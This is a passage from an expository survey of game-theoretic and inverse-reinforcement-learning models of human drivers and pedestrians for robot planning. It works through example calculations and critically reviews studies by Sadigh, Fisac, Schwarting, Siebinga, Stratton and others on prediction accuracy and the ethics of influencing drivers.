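Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, let the driver's reward depend on what the robot does. For any plan u_R that the robot might follow, the driver chooses the response that is best for her:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

The robot chooses the plan that turns out best for itself once she has responded:

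u_R* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

Here x₀ is the present state of both cars, each u is a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and R_H and R_R are the total rewards over that sequence. The first optimisation is nested inside the second because the robot must work out how she would respond to a plan before it can score that plan. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. The robot carries out only the first step of its plan, then solves the whole problem again.

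Suppose the robot pulls in front of a driver, going a m/s slower than she is, and she responds by slowing down by h m/s. She dislikes losing speed and dislikes closing on the car in front, so her reward is R_H = −h² − (a − h)², and her best response is h = a/2. The designers want her to slow down, so they give the robot 8 points for each m/s she slows and subtract the square of its own loss of speed. The robot's reward is therefore R_R = 8h − a². Substituting h = a/2 gives 4a − a², which is highest at a = 2. The robot pulls in 2 m/s slower than she is going, and she slows by 1 m/s. A planner that treated h as fixed would choose a = 0, because slowing the robot would only reduce R_R.

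In real driving there is no formula for her best response. The planner improves its plan in small steps, and for that it needs the derivative

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor, the change in her response when the plan changes slightly, is difficult because u_H* is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh and colleagues obtain it by *implicit differentiation*. At her best response, the slope of R_H with respect to her own actions is zero, and it must still be zero after the robot alters its plan and she readjusts. Differentiating that condition gives

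∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In the example, the two second derivatives are −4 and 2, so the result is ½, which agrees with h = a/2. The computer can therefore solve for her best response to a plan once, rather than again for every small variation of the plan. This brings planning close to real time. But the derivative covers only small adjustments in her response, such as braking a little harder. It doesn't show whether a slightly bolder plan would make her change lanes instead.

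### What the robot cars did

The researchers learned the driver's reward from demonstrations in a driving simulator, using Levine and Koltun's local method. They then gave the robot car various rewards and let the optimisation find the manoeuvres, without programming any signals. When the robot was rewarded only for getting ahead quickly, it merged in front of the driver and relied on her to brake, whereas a planner that treated her as a moving obstacle merged behind her.

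Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation, describes a test with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the robot's reward was only for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the others, the designers added a reward for a particular effect on the driver:

| Rewarded effect | What the robot did | Result compared with control | Test statistic |
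|---|---|---|---|
| She slows down | Merged in front of her | Lower speed | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| She moves left or right | Occupied two lanes ahead of her | Moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| She crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

All three effects were highly significant (p < 0.0001). But the drivers' movements did not exactly match those the model predicted, and a robot needs little understanding of people to make a driver brake by pulling in front of her. The study therefore supports the direction of the model's predictions more than their accuracy. The drivers also faced no physical danger. Siebinga and colleagues later tested this type of driver model more rigorously, on recorded motorway traffic.

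In this version, one set of reward weights stands for all drivers. Sadigh's dissertation also describes a robot that works out what sort of driver it has met by provoking a reaction. It keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights, and its reward includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty:

λ · (H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}))

where H is the entropy of those probabilities, b_t and b_{t+1} are the probabilities before and after the driver reacts, and λ sets how much the robot values information. If attentive drivers brake for a car that edges into their lane nine times in ten, and distracted drivers one time in ten, then one nudge followed by braking raises the probability that she is attentive from 50 to 90 per cent. Driving quietly alongside her would reveal almost nothing. In simulations and with real drivers, the robot edged into lanes, braked in front of people and inched forward at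 junctions.

Eight people took part, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing robot identified their state more accurately than one that only watched. However, Sadigh reports that the robot's ordinary reward was not enough to keep it safe, and that it sometimes came dangerously close to the other car or collided with it.

### Can a driver see the robot's plan?

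In the nested equations, the driver responds to the whole of u_R, including the part that the robot has not yet carried out. A real driver can only extrapolate from what the robot has done so far. Sadigh assumes that the driver's estimate matches the robot's true plan, because the plan is too short for the two to differ much, and accepts that the model would fail with an adversarial driver. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also notes that leader–follower models assume that other drivers keep to the hierarchy, an assumption that fails when the supposed follower has no intention of giving way.

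*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2018) found that the assumption could do harm. In one simulation, a planner of this type with a two-second horizon was behind a driver holding a steady 24 m/s. At every step it expected her to accelerate out of the way, but she never did, and the robot had to brake abruptly. In another, the team added a term to its own planner for the derivative of the driver's response. The robot then tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and hit her. Without that term, it overtook first and merged safely.

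Their alternative splits the problem in two. A short-range planner looks half a second ahead with a detailed model of the car. A "strategic" game covers five seconds in half-second steps with a much simpler model, and its result tells the short-range planner how promising each end state is:

R = Σ r_A(x_t, u_A, u_H) + V(x_M)

The sum is the robot's reward over the next half-second, and V(x_M) is the value of the strategic game starting from x_M, the state at the end of that half-second. In the game, the driver sees where both cars are and what the robot is doing at that moment. She can anticipate the robot's later choices because she knows its reward, but it has no fixed plan for her to accommodate, and both can change their actions at every step. She cares about safety, progress and staying in the left lane, and chooses by the noisily rational rule.

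When the robot started behind a slower driver, the short-range planner alone never got it past her. With the strategic game added, the robot first drove up close behind her to encourage her to move over. If she stayed in her lane, it changed lanes and overtook. The robot overtook at β = 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because a lower β makes the driver less predictable and overtaking riskier. The driver in all these tests was a simulation that could foresee the robot's path for half a second, so the tests show how the planners differ but not how people would react. The game has about 227,000 states even for two cars on a straight road. Fisac and colleagues computed it in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

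### Equilibria and concern for others

Another way to remove the leader is to have both drivers optimise at once and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, where each driver's plan is the best available given the other's. This can change the forecast. In the earlier example, the robot's best choice for any fixed h is a = 0, and her best response to that is h = 0. Neither slows down, because the robot can no longer commit to a plan that forces her to adapt.

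Equilibrium models assume that each driver knows what the others want. Sadigh objects that people do not solve games in everyday tasks, and that there may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. At a merge, for example, "the driver goes first" and "the robot goes first" can both be equilibria. Schwarting and colleagues use an equilibrium model but accept that drivers do not calculate this way. They claim only that the model captures drivers' decisions, which is again the "as if" reading.

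They also drop the assumption that drivers are selfish. A driver's utility combines her own reward r₁ with another driver's reward r₂, according to her social value orientation φ, the angle from psychology that *SocialTraj* also uses:

g₁ = cos(φ) · r₁ + sin(φ) · r₂

An egoist has an angle φ of 0°, a prosocial person 45° and a pure altruist 90°. A competitive person, who gains from the other's loss, has an angle of −45°. Suppose a robot is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and braking to let it through would lower a driver's reward by 1 point and raise the robot's by 2. An egoist scores −1 for braking and drives on, while a prosocial driver scores 0.71 and brakes. The choice switches from driving on to braking at about 27°. The robot estimates φ by predicting the driver's path for many candidate angles and choosing the angle whose prediction is closest to what the driver does.

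Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded merges on a Californian motorway. The baseline had each driver treat the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes:

| Model of the drivers | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Others as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium, all drivers egoistic | 0.95 |
| Equilibrium, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Equilibrium, angle re-estimated throughout | 0.75 |

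Most of the improvement came from the angle, and little from the game itself. A 25 per cent cut in squared error is a cut of about 13 per cent in distance error. The angle is also less like a character trait than its name suggests. In one merge, a driver's estimated orientation went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds, as she opened a gap and then closed it. Merging drivers were estimated to be more competitive than others (p < 0.002), but any driver whose lane is about to end has reason to push in. As with β, the angle may partly reflect whatever the reward function leaves out.

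### Adjusting without anticipating

At the other extreme, a model can let the person react but assume that she foresees nothing. In *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, a 2015 forerunner of the reaching study described earlier, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson recorded two people standing side by side and placing coloured balls on pegs. Their modelled person knows her partner's current posture, plans a reach as though the partner will stay still, and plans again a moment later from the new positions. As in the later study, she cares about smoothness and distance from her partner.

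Across seven reaches, each predicted with weights learned from the other six, repeated replanning made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the average error on a measure of joint positions from 31.0 to 35.3. On a separate reach, chosen because the partner's arm got in the way, replanning lowered the error from 52.9 to 44.9, since the single-plan forecast passed through the partner's arm. One pair of people and one difficult reach are limited evidence, but it is plausible that modelling reactions helps when people obstruct each other.

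### Inferring several rewards at once

Most methods for learning a reward treat the demonstrator as acting alone. When several people respond to one another, an observer has to solve an *inverse game*. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines this as a game without its payoffs, plus a record of the players' behaviour. The task is to find payoffs that would make that behaviour an equilibrium.

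This introduces a new ambiguity, because behaviour depends on beliefs about others as well as on preferences. Suppose a car pulls in 4 m/s slower than the driver in the earlier example, and she slows by 3 m/s instead of the expected 2. She may dislike closing on other cars three times as much as the model assumed. Or her preferences may match the model, and she may have expected the car to slow to 6 m/s below her speed. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) addresses this by inferring what each person believes everyone's objectives are. With three drivers, that means nine sets of parameters instead of three. Some may be impossible to recover, because a belief that doesn't affect a driver's path can't be inferred from the data.

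Given so much ambiguity, relying on a single best estimate of everyone's objectives is risky. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) therefore trains a neural network with a built-in Nash equilibrium solver to produce a probability distribution over those objectives. In the paper's experiments, the robot made safer decisions with this approach than with maximum-likelihood estimates, without becoming less efficient.

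When a robot takes part in the interaction, its own behaviour changes the data it learns from. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the reward that best explains how the other party behaved while the robot followed its current policy. The outer problem is to improve the robot's policy using that reward. The robot then interacts again and collects new data. The two parties' rewards can be related in any way, whereas earlier interactive methods assumed that they were identical or exact opposites.

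As in Sadigh's planner, improving the outer solution requires a derivative through the inner one, and the formula again contains an inverted matrix of second derivatives. Mao and colleagues approximate it with random perturbations, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the interaction instead of its square. In a simulated task where a robot and a person navigate around each other, their robot scored −21.1, close to the −20.2 of a method given both true rewards. A method that assumed a shared reward scored −54.2, and one that learned from demonstrations recorded beforehand scored −101.5. The simulated person followed a reward exactly, so these results do not show how well the method would infer a real person's reward.

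### Exploiting cautious drivers

A planner that predicts people will brake to avoid a crash can exploit this at their expense. In the example, the robot gains 4 points by pulling in front of the driver, and she loses 2. A more cautious driver, who dislikes closing on another car three times as much, brakes more readily, so the robot gains more by cutting in front of her. It pulls in 3 m/s slower than she is going, instead of 2 m/s, and she loses 6.75 points. Optimising the robot's reward therefore leads it to treat cautious drivers worst, even though the reward has no term for caution.

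Sun and colleagues observe that as robot cars get better at optimising selfish rewards, their behaviour goes from too conservative to too aggressive. Some researchers design robot cars to influence other drivers in ways those drivers may well resent. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a robot car tests how fast the driver behind wants to go, and if she is in a hurry, it brakes to block her until she moves into another lane.

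Defenders reply that drivers influence one another all the time. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh gives the example of a car that nudges into a lane so that others slow down, and argues that robot cars can use such effects to make traffic safer and more efficient. In *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023) use planned influence to smooth traffic and restrain aggressive drivers. These are better aims than getting ahead, but the drivers being influenced have not agreed to them either. A company can also install the same manoeuvre in thousands of cars, which makes it a policy rather than one impatient driver's habit.

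Timid robots have drawbacks too. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, a virtual-reality study, starts from the concern that people may take advantage of cars that always avoid conflict. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts want courteous, non-threatening driving that earns trust, but warn against caution that disrupts traffic.

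The most practical response is to change the robot's reward. Fisac and colleagues point out that a better model of interaction need not make a car aggressive, since its designers decide what it optimises. Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term, which penalises the robot for losses it causes others, and simulated cars then left more space when merging in front of people. In the example, giving the driver's losses a weight of 2 in the robot's reward cuts the ordinary driver's loss from 2 points to 0.5 and the cautious driver's from 6.75 to about 1.1.

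The courtesy term depends on the robot's model of the driver, because it counts only the harms represented in R_H. If R_H has no term for fear, the planner will not penalise a manoeuvre for frightening her, however heavily the designers weight courtesy.

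## How well does the model predict real people?

Many of the methods described so far passed tests on simulated people who followed the kind of reward the model assumed. Recordings of real walkers and drivers are a harder test, because nobody knows what reward they follow, or whether they follow one at all. The model in Ziebart's 2008 taxi study passed such a test for routes through a city. Results are more mixed for forecasts of the next few seconds, which a robot needs.

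### Successes from 2009 to 2020

A year after the taxi study, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues applied maximum-entropy learning to people on foot in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009). They learned a cost function from features of the surroundings, so that a robot could reuse it when the surroundings changed or in a different place. They reported a measurable improvement when a robot used the forecasts to balance its travel time against disruption to pedestrians. Largely the same team tested a related model on people walking around an office in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009). The CMU Robotics Institute writes that its planning-based forecasts of people beat "the typical linear models". That is a modest standard if those models simply extend a person's current motion in a straight line, since people indoors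 have to walk around furniture.

*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that predicts the movements of several people at once. The model assigns a probability to each way the people could get around one another, such as who passes whom on the left, and then a distribution over the exact paths for each. It assumes that people cooperate so that everyone reaches their destination as comfortably as possible.

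The researchers used two sets of recordings. In the first, four people spent an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 m, memorising newspaper articles posted at numbered places. At a signal they all walked to their next article, and often had to avoid one another. The second was 12 minutes of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. The team learned the model's weights from four fifths of each set and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. On both sets, the model's position errors over the next four seconds were smaller than those of the team's own earlier method and two standard crowd models. One of these crowd models, the social forces model, treats pedestrians as particles drawn towards their goals and pushed away from each other. The other assumes each person chooses a velocity that avoids a collision if everyone does their share of the avoiding.

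The comparison was fair, because the researchers tuned the crowd models on the same features. But they also gave every method each person's destination, taken from the end of the recording, whereas a robot would have to guess the destination. The laboratory result shows only that the weights still work for new encounters among the same four people, so the hotel recordings are the better evidence. The researchers did not include a constant-velocity forecast in the comparison.

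Kretzschmar and colleagues also showed ten people 40 animations each and asked which ones came from real walkers. The viewers judged 79 per cent of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68 per cent of the new model's animations, 40 per cent of the earlier method's and 35 per cent of the social forces model's. This is good evidence that the new model's movements look natural, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because people may not walk the way others expect them to.

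For driving, the most encouraging of these early results comes from Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They took 100 cars from recordings of morning traffic on US Highway 101, half of which changed lane. The model generates about 30 candidate trajectories for the next five seconds, each with a different final speed or lane, and chooses among them by the noisily rational rule. Its reward covers speed, comfort, the time gaps to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and how hard the driver makes others brake. These are the average distances between the predicted and real positions after five seconds:

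| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| A separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard traffic-simulation rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The scoring favoured the reward models. For these, Huang and colleagues counted only the closest of the three most probable trajectories, whereas the other two models made one prediction each. Candidates in the same lane whose final speeds differ by 1 m/s end 2.5 m apart. If the top three are neighbours, the real car can finish anywhere in a 7.5 m stretch and still be within 1.25 m of one of them. With a single prediction, that stretch is 2.5 m long.

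The error for personal rewards is also too low because most of the test clips share several seconds with training clips. Each car spent 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded section, and the researchers cut this into 50 five-second clips, 35 for training and 15 for testing, so the clips must overlap. The error for the shared reward, which was learned from 150 clips of 20 cars, is a better guide to how well a robot would predict an unfamiliar driver. Both reward models were given the recorded paths of the surrounding cars. When they forecast those paths too, the errors rose only slightly, to 2.32 m for personal rewards and 2.72 m for the shared one.

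The reward models probably predicted better than the simpler ones, but the scoring makes it impossible to tell by how much. A comparison within the study avoids this problem. Removing the feature for making others brake raised the shared reward's error from 2.68 to 3.41 m. This agrees with the earlier finding by Sun's group that a courtesy term improves predictions of lane changes.

### Replaying 3,279 lane changes

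Siebinga and colleagues tested whether a driver model drives the way people do on a real road. The model was their four-feature version of the one Sadigh's group had used to influence people in a simulator.

The data came from drones filming German motorways. In 57 recordings, there were 5,581 cases in which a vehicle made a single lane change to the left. The algorithm, run separately on each case, found a set of weights for 3,279 of them and failed for the other 2,302.

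Levine and Koltun's learning method needs a reward that forms a hill around the recorded movement. In 97 per cent of the cases where it failed, the data pushed the algorithm strongly towards rewarding drivers for departing from their desired speed, which turns the hill into a valley. This happened in none of the 100 successful cases the researchers checked. The desired speed was the highest in the recording, so a driver who spent most of the clip well below it may have appeared to be avoiding it. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that such a feature may not suit real traffic, although forcing its weight to be negative might also have prevented the failures.

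For the cases that worked, they combined each set of weights with a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action. They put this simulated driver, or agent, in the recorded driver's starting position and let the surrounding vehicles follow their real paths. These were generous conditions. Each agent faced the same scene from which its weights came, and it knew in advance how every nearby vehicle would move. All the real drivers had changed lane safely. The agents did the following:

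| Behaviour | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If the failed fits count as misses, the model reproduced 24 per cent of the original lane changes.

The agents that did change lane left smaller safety margins than real drivers. As they crossed the lane marking, their time to collision (the time until a car would hit the one in front if neither changed speed) was typically about two seconds, compared with five for the real drivers. The time gap to the vehicle in front averaged 0.85 seconds for the agents and 1.05 for the drivers. Both differences were highly statistically significant, but the effect sizes were only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so they are much less serious than the crashes. Agents that stayed in their lane tended to tailgate, whereas real drivers let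 the distance vary around a preferred gap.

Either kind of error could cause a robot car to choose the wrong action. If its model predicts that a driver will stay in her lane and she pulls out, the car may accelerate into the space she is about to take. If the model predicts that everyone will tailgate, the car may not merge even when it safely could.

### Was the reward wrong, or the idea of optimising?

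Siebinga and colleagues examined a random selection of the agents' drives to find an explanation. In some cases, no weights could have produced the right behaviour. For example, a driver may move into a slow, crowded left lane to eventually pass a lorry further ahead. The agent plans only 0.2 seconds ahead, so its plan never includes the benefit of passing the lorry, and the closeness feature penalises it for approaching the cars on the left.

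In other cases, learning made the effects of a poor feature worse. Suppose a driver is 60 m behind a lorry and pulls out 10 m in front of a car in the left lane that is going at her speed. With the feature widths that the researchers chose, her measured closeness to that car jumps from about 1 per cent of the maximum to 80 per cent. The manoeuvre may be safe, since the other car isn't gaining on her, but the feature ignores speed. The algorithm can fit her choice only by giving closeness to other cars a very small negative weight. An agent with that weight still gains nothing from moving towards the car on the left, so it stays in its lane and drives into the lorry, because the penalty for being close to the lorry is also very small. Siebinga and colleagues would have expected the same feature, with sensible weights chosen by hand, only to cause lane changes at the wrong moment.

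The horizon was only 0.2 seconds long. The researchers copied its length of five frames from earlier work, but used the frame rate of the drone footage, 25 frames per second. They also capped sideways acceleration at 1.63 m/s², so an agent driving straight ahead can move only about 3 cm sideways within its horizon. It will begin a lane change only if those few centimetres raise its reward. An agent going 5 m/s faster than the lorry in front gets just 1 m closer in that time, so it has little warning of a crash.

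The study cannot show how much of the failure came from the horizon and how much from the features, because it did not vary the horizon length or the set of features. Siebinga and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the features, and they expect similar failures from other rewards that measure closeness by distance alone. This is plausible, but they based it on inspecting some of the drives and did not test the time-to-collision feature they recommend instead.

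The results are even weaker evidence about whether drivers optimise. Suppose a driver chose perfectly, with a ten-second horizon and close attention to other cars' speeds. A model with a 0.2-second horizon and no feature for closing speed would still give a wrong estimate of what she wanted, and might crash when planning on her behalf. The agents always chose the best action, which may have contributed to the crashes, and Siebinga and colleagues suggest adding some randomness. But if crashing into the lorry has the highest reward, it will also be the most probable outcome under the noisily rational rule.

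The highway study by Huang and colleagues gives some reason to blame the details of the model. It also assumes that drivers choose by reward, but it uses a five-second horizon and measures risk by time gaps. The researchers fixed the collision penalty at a high value because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it. That choice rules out the worst failure in the German study, where the learned reward did not penalise drivers for being close to others. However, the two studies used different roads and different measures of success, and Huang and colleagues do not report how often their model's most probable trajectory ended in a collision. A direct test would run both rewards on the same lane changes, with the same horizon, and compare how many collisions each produced.

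Other evidence suggests that the choice of reward matters a great deal. Siebinga and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Naumann and colleagues found substantial differences in how well various cost functions suit different driving situations. A reward that works for following another car may therefore fail at a junction. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat each new set of features as a new model and validate it separately. By that standard, their result counts against one widely cited driver model and others with similar features, and a success with different features would not change that.

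### Two people and a robot in a small room

Recordings can't show how people behave around the robot that is predicting their motion. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. Two participants at a time carried blocks across a 3.5 m by 3.5 m space to build towers, while a robot drove back and forth between the same workstations at up to 0.3 m/s. Michigan used a slim robot weighing 24.5 kg, and Toulouse used one twice as wide, weighing 227 kg.

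Each pair completed five trials. The robot used the same planner in every trial, but with different forecasts of how people would move. In one trial it had no forecasts and ignored people. In the other four, it assumed that people would stand still, assumed that they would keep their current velocity, used a neural network trained on footage of pedestrians, or used CoHAN, a cooperative planner. CoHAN has a hand-written cost function that covers factors such as safe distances, visibility and speed, and it finds the paths for the people and the robot that jointly minimise this cost.

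The researchers measured accuracy by the *average displacement error*, the standard measure in this field:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t − s_t*‖

where s_t is the predicted position at step t, s_t* is the real one, and T is the number of steps. Here the forecasts covered 4.8 seconds in 12 steps. The mean errors were:

| Forecast | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
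| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Cooperative cost model | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

At Michigan, the cooperative model did worse than assuming that people would not move. In Toulouse, it was only 2 cm less accurate than the constant-velocity forecast. The room may have favoured the constant-velocity forecast. When a forecast reached the edge of the floor, the researchers kept the person there for the remaining steps. The workstations stood along the edge, so a straight-line forecast would often have ended near a place where the person was likely to stop.

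This tests one cooperative cost model, CoHAN's, and nobody fitted its costs to demonstrations by these participants. It therefore does not show that learned rewards predict badly. A reward learned from demonstrations in the same room, with the workstations as possible goals, might have predicted their movements much better or no better.

The study does provide evidence against the assumption of cooperation. Stratton and colleagues calculated how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions that would have happened if everyone had kept going. A positive score means moving out of the way, zero means making no adjustment, and a negative score means moving further into the other's path. At Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and people averaged −0.04. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 and people averaged 0.02. People did significantly less than the robot at both sites, and at Michigan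 they did not make way for it on average.

CoHAN assumes that people and the robot cooperate equally, which may explain why its errors were so much larger at Michigan. The researchers suspect that the small robot was easier to ignore, and they saw people there reach around it to place their blocks. But the sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of size. Kretzschmar's group had found cooperation a reasonable assumption for people walking among others in an office, but it may hold less well between people and a slow robot.

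### Why a lower error did not help

Lower forecast errors went with fewer completed tasks, both for the people alone and for people and robot together, although the researchers had expected better forecasts to make everyone more productive and more comfortable. Lower errors had no significant relationship with discomfort or most measures of workload, but they did go with smoother movement by people. The robot that ignored people reached its own goals fastest, and the combined output was higher with it than with the neural network or CoHAN. However, people were less comfortable around it than around the robot that used the neural network.

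Someone who walks faster finishes more tasks and covers more ground in 4.8 seconds, so the same forecasting method will tend to miss her position by more metres. The correlation between accurate forecasts and fewer finished tasks therefore doesn't show that accurate forecasts slow people down. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between people, but people who walked faster in some trials than in others could still have produced some of the correlation.

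A more basic problem is that very different mistakes can have the same average displacement error. Suppose a woman walks straight ahead at 1 m/s. Forecasts of 0.6 m/s and 1.4 m/s both have an average error of 1.04 m over the 12 steps. If a robot wants to cross her path 3 m in front of her, the slow forecast gives it five seconds to get across when it has only three, so it may block her way. With the fast forecast, it waits unnecessarily. When Stratton and colleagues grouped forecasts with nearly the same average error, the errors in speed and directness still varied widely within each group.

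A forecast can also have a small average error and still be impossible. If someone is equally likely to pass 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of a table, a forecast that always picks the left is off by 0 or 2 m, for an average of 1 m. A forecast that goes straight through the table is always off by 1 m, so it gets the same score. Squaring the errors, the usual alternative, would give the path through the table a better score. Siebinga and colleagues make a similar point about crashes on the road. A forecast can be close to a driver's real path and still put her car inside another one, so they counted collisions and lane changes before comparing any distances.

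The average error also cannot measure the accuracy of a forecast's probabilities, which a planner like the drone's uses to decide where the drone may fly. In the table example, a model that gives each side a probability of one half is exactly right, but a researcher has to reduce its forecast to a single path to calculate the displacement error. Scoring the best of several paths, as Huang and colleagues did, keeps some of the alternatives but ignores the probability the model gave each one.

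Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Bi3*, which describes the data from the same experiment, that the robot moved in similar ways with the constant-velocity, neural and cooperative forecasts, but that people rated the three very differently. The published averages support the claim about ratings mainly in Toulouse. The dataset includes only 17 people's answers from Michigan, where discomfort averaged 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0 for the three forecasts on a nine-point scale. In Toulouse, discomfort averaged 2.4 with the constant-velocity forecast and 3.2 with the cooperative one, although the average errors of those two forecasts differed by only 2 cm.

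## What happens when people depart from the model in systematic ways?

The noisily rational model allows only for random mistakes. Suppose a woman has two ways of walking to her desk, one of them 2 m longer. If she takes the longer way at random on one trip in ten, β = 1.1 reproduces her behaviour. No value of β can reproduce it if she takes the longer way on nine trips in ten, because the model never makes a worse option more probable than the best one. Its closest match is an even split, at β = 0. A robot that keeps re-estimating β, as the drone did, can detect that its model is failing, but its forecast will not favour the longer way, which she usually takes.

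Consistent errors can harm both a robot's predictions and the help it gives. Designers who fit a reward to this woman's trips might conclude that she likes the windows along the longer way. That reward would predict her trips to this desk well, but it could fail when she moves to another office. It would also be wrong about what she wants, so a guide robot that led her past more windows wouldn't help her.

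The economists' duplicates problem is one source of consistent error. Others are how people handle risk, what they believe about the physical world, what they notice and what they are used to.

### Risk

In the best-known version of Allais's problem, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million the first time and the chance of $5 million the second time. Nobody who maximises expected utility would make both choices, whatever their utility function, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each.

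The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed *prospect theory* to describe how people actually make such choices. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built it into a robot's human model. A reward R and a probability p become

v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Exponents a and b below 1 make each extra dollar count for less than the one before, and λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. With γ below 1, the model overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 in 1992, which turns a 5 per cent risk into 11 per cent and a 95 per cent risk into 85 per cent. The robot weights the adjusted rewards by the adjusted probabilities, adds them up, and uses the total in place of the expected reward in the noisily rational formula.

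Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, or a fine for returning the car late if they stopped. When the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most still chose to stop.

A self-driving car waiting to turn left across a driver's path needs to predict whether she will stop or accelerate. Suppose stopping means a $50 late fine and accelerating means a 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket. The ticket costs her $25 on average, but if she treats 5 per cent as 11 per cent, she weighs it as a $56 loss and stops. A robot that assumes she handles probabilities correctly can explain this only by inferring that a $500 ticket feels to her like losing at least $1,000. With that reward, it predicts her behaviour correctly at this junction.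 At another, where the risk is 50 per cent and the late fine is $300, it predicts that she will stop, because half of $1,000 is more than $300. But with γ = 0.69, she treats 50 per cent as about 45 per cent and weighs the ticket as a $227 loss, so she accelerates towards the turning car.

In a second task, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Of 50 people asked online, 84 per cent chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model could at best predict an even split, while the risk-aware model closely matched the actual shares.

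That close fit is weak evidence for prospect theory, because Kwon and colleagues fitted the model's extra parameters to the same shares. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains (a = 0.88 and γ = 0.61), the model would value the unstable tower more highly, by 15.7 to 14.0. When ten people built towers with the real arm, they finished sooner if the arm used the risk-aware model, because it reached less often for the cup they wanted. But any model that predicted the stable tower would have saved time in this way, including a simple count of earlier choices.

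Kwon and colleagues reported a better test in a 2021 version of the paper. They fitted both models to 17 people's moves in one maze, then tested the models on the same people's moves in another. The risk-aware model predicted better (p < 0.05). Twelve of the 17 people chose a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a guaranteed 2. Yet 15 of the 17 chose a safe road worth about 0.9 points over one that offered 1.6 points with a 5 per cent risk of losing 8.4, although the risky road was worth more on average. Giving too much weight to small probabilities can explain both choices.

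Ignoring such errors does limited damage. In the driving study, people chose the better option 93 per cent of the time when the expected rewards were far apart.

### False beliefs about how things move

A driver going at 15 m/s thinks the road is dry, so she expects to brake at 8 m/s² and stop in about 14 m. The road is actually icy, so she can brake at only 2 m/s² and needs about 56 m. She starts braking 20 m before a junction and slides into it. A robot that assumes she knew about the ice will infer that she didn't mind entering the junction. To predict her correctly, the robot needs her beliefs to work out when she will brake and the real physics to work out where the car will go.

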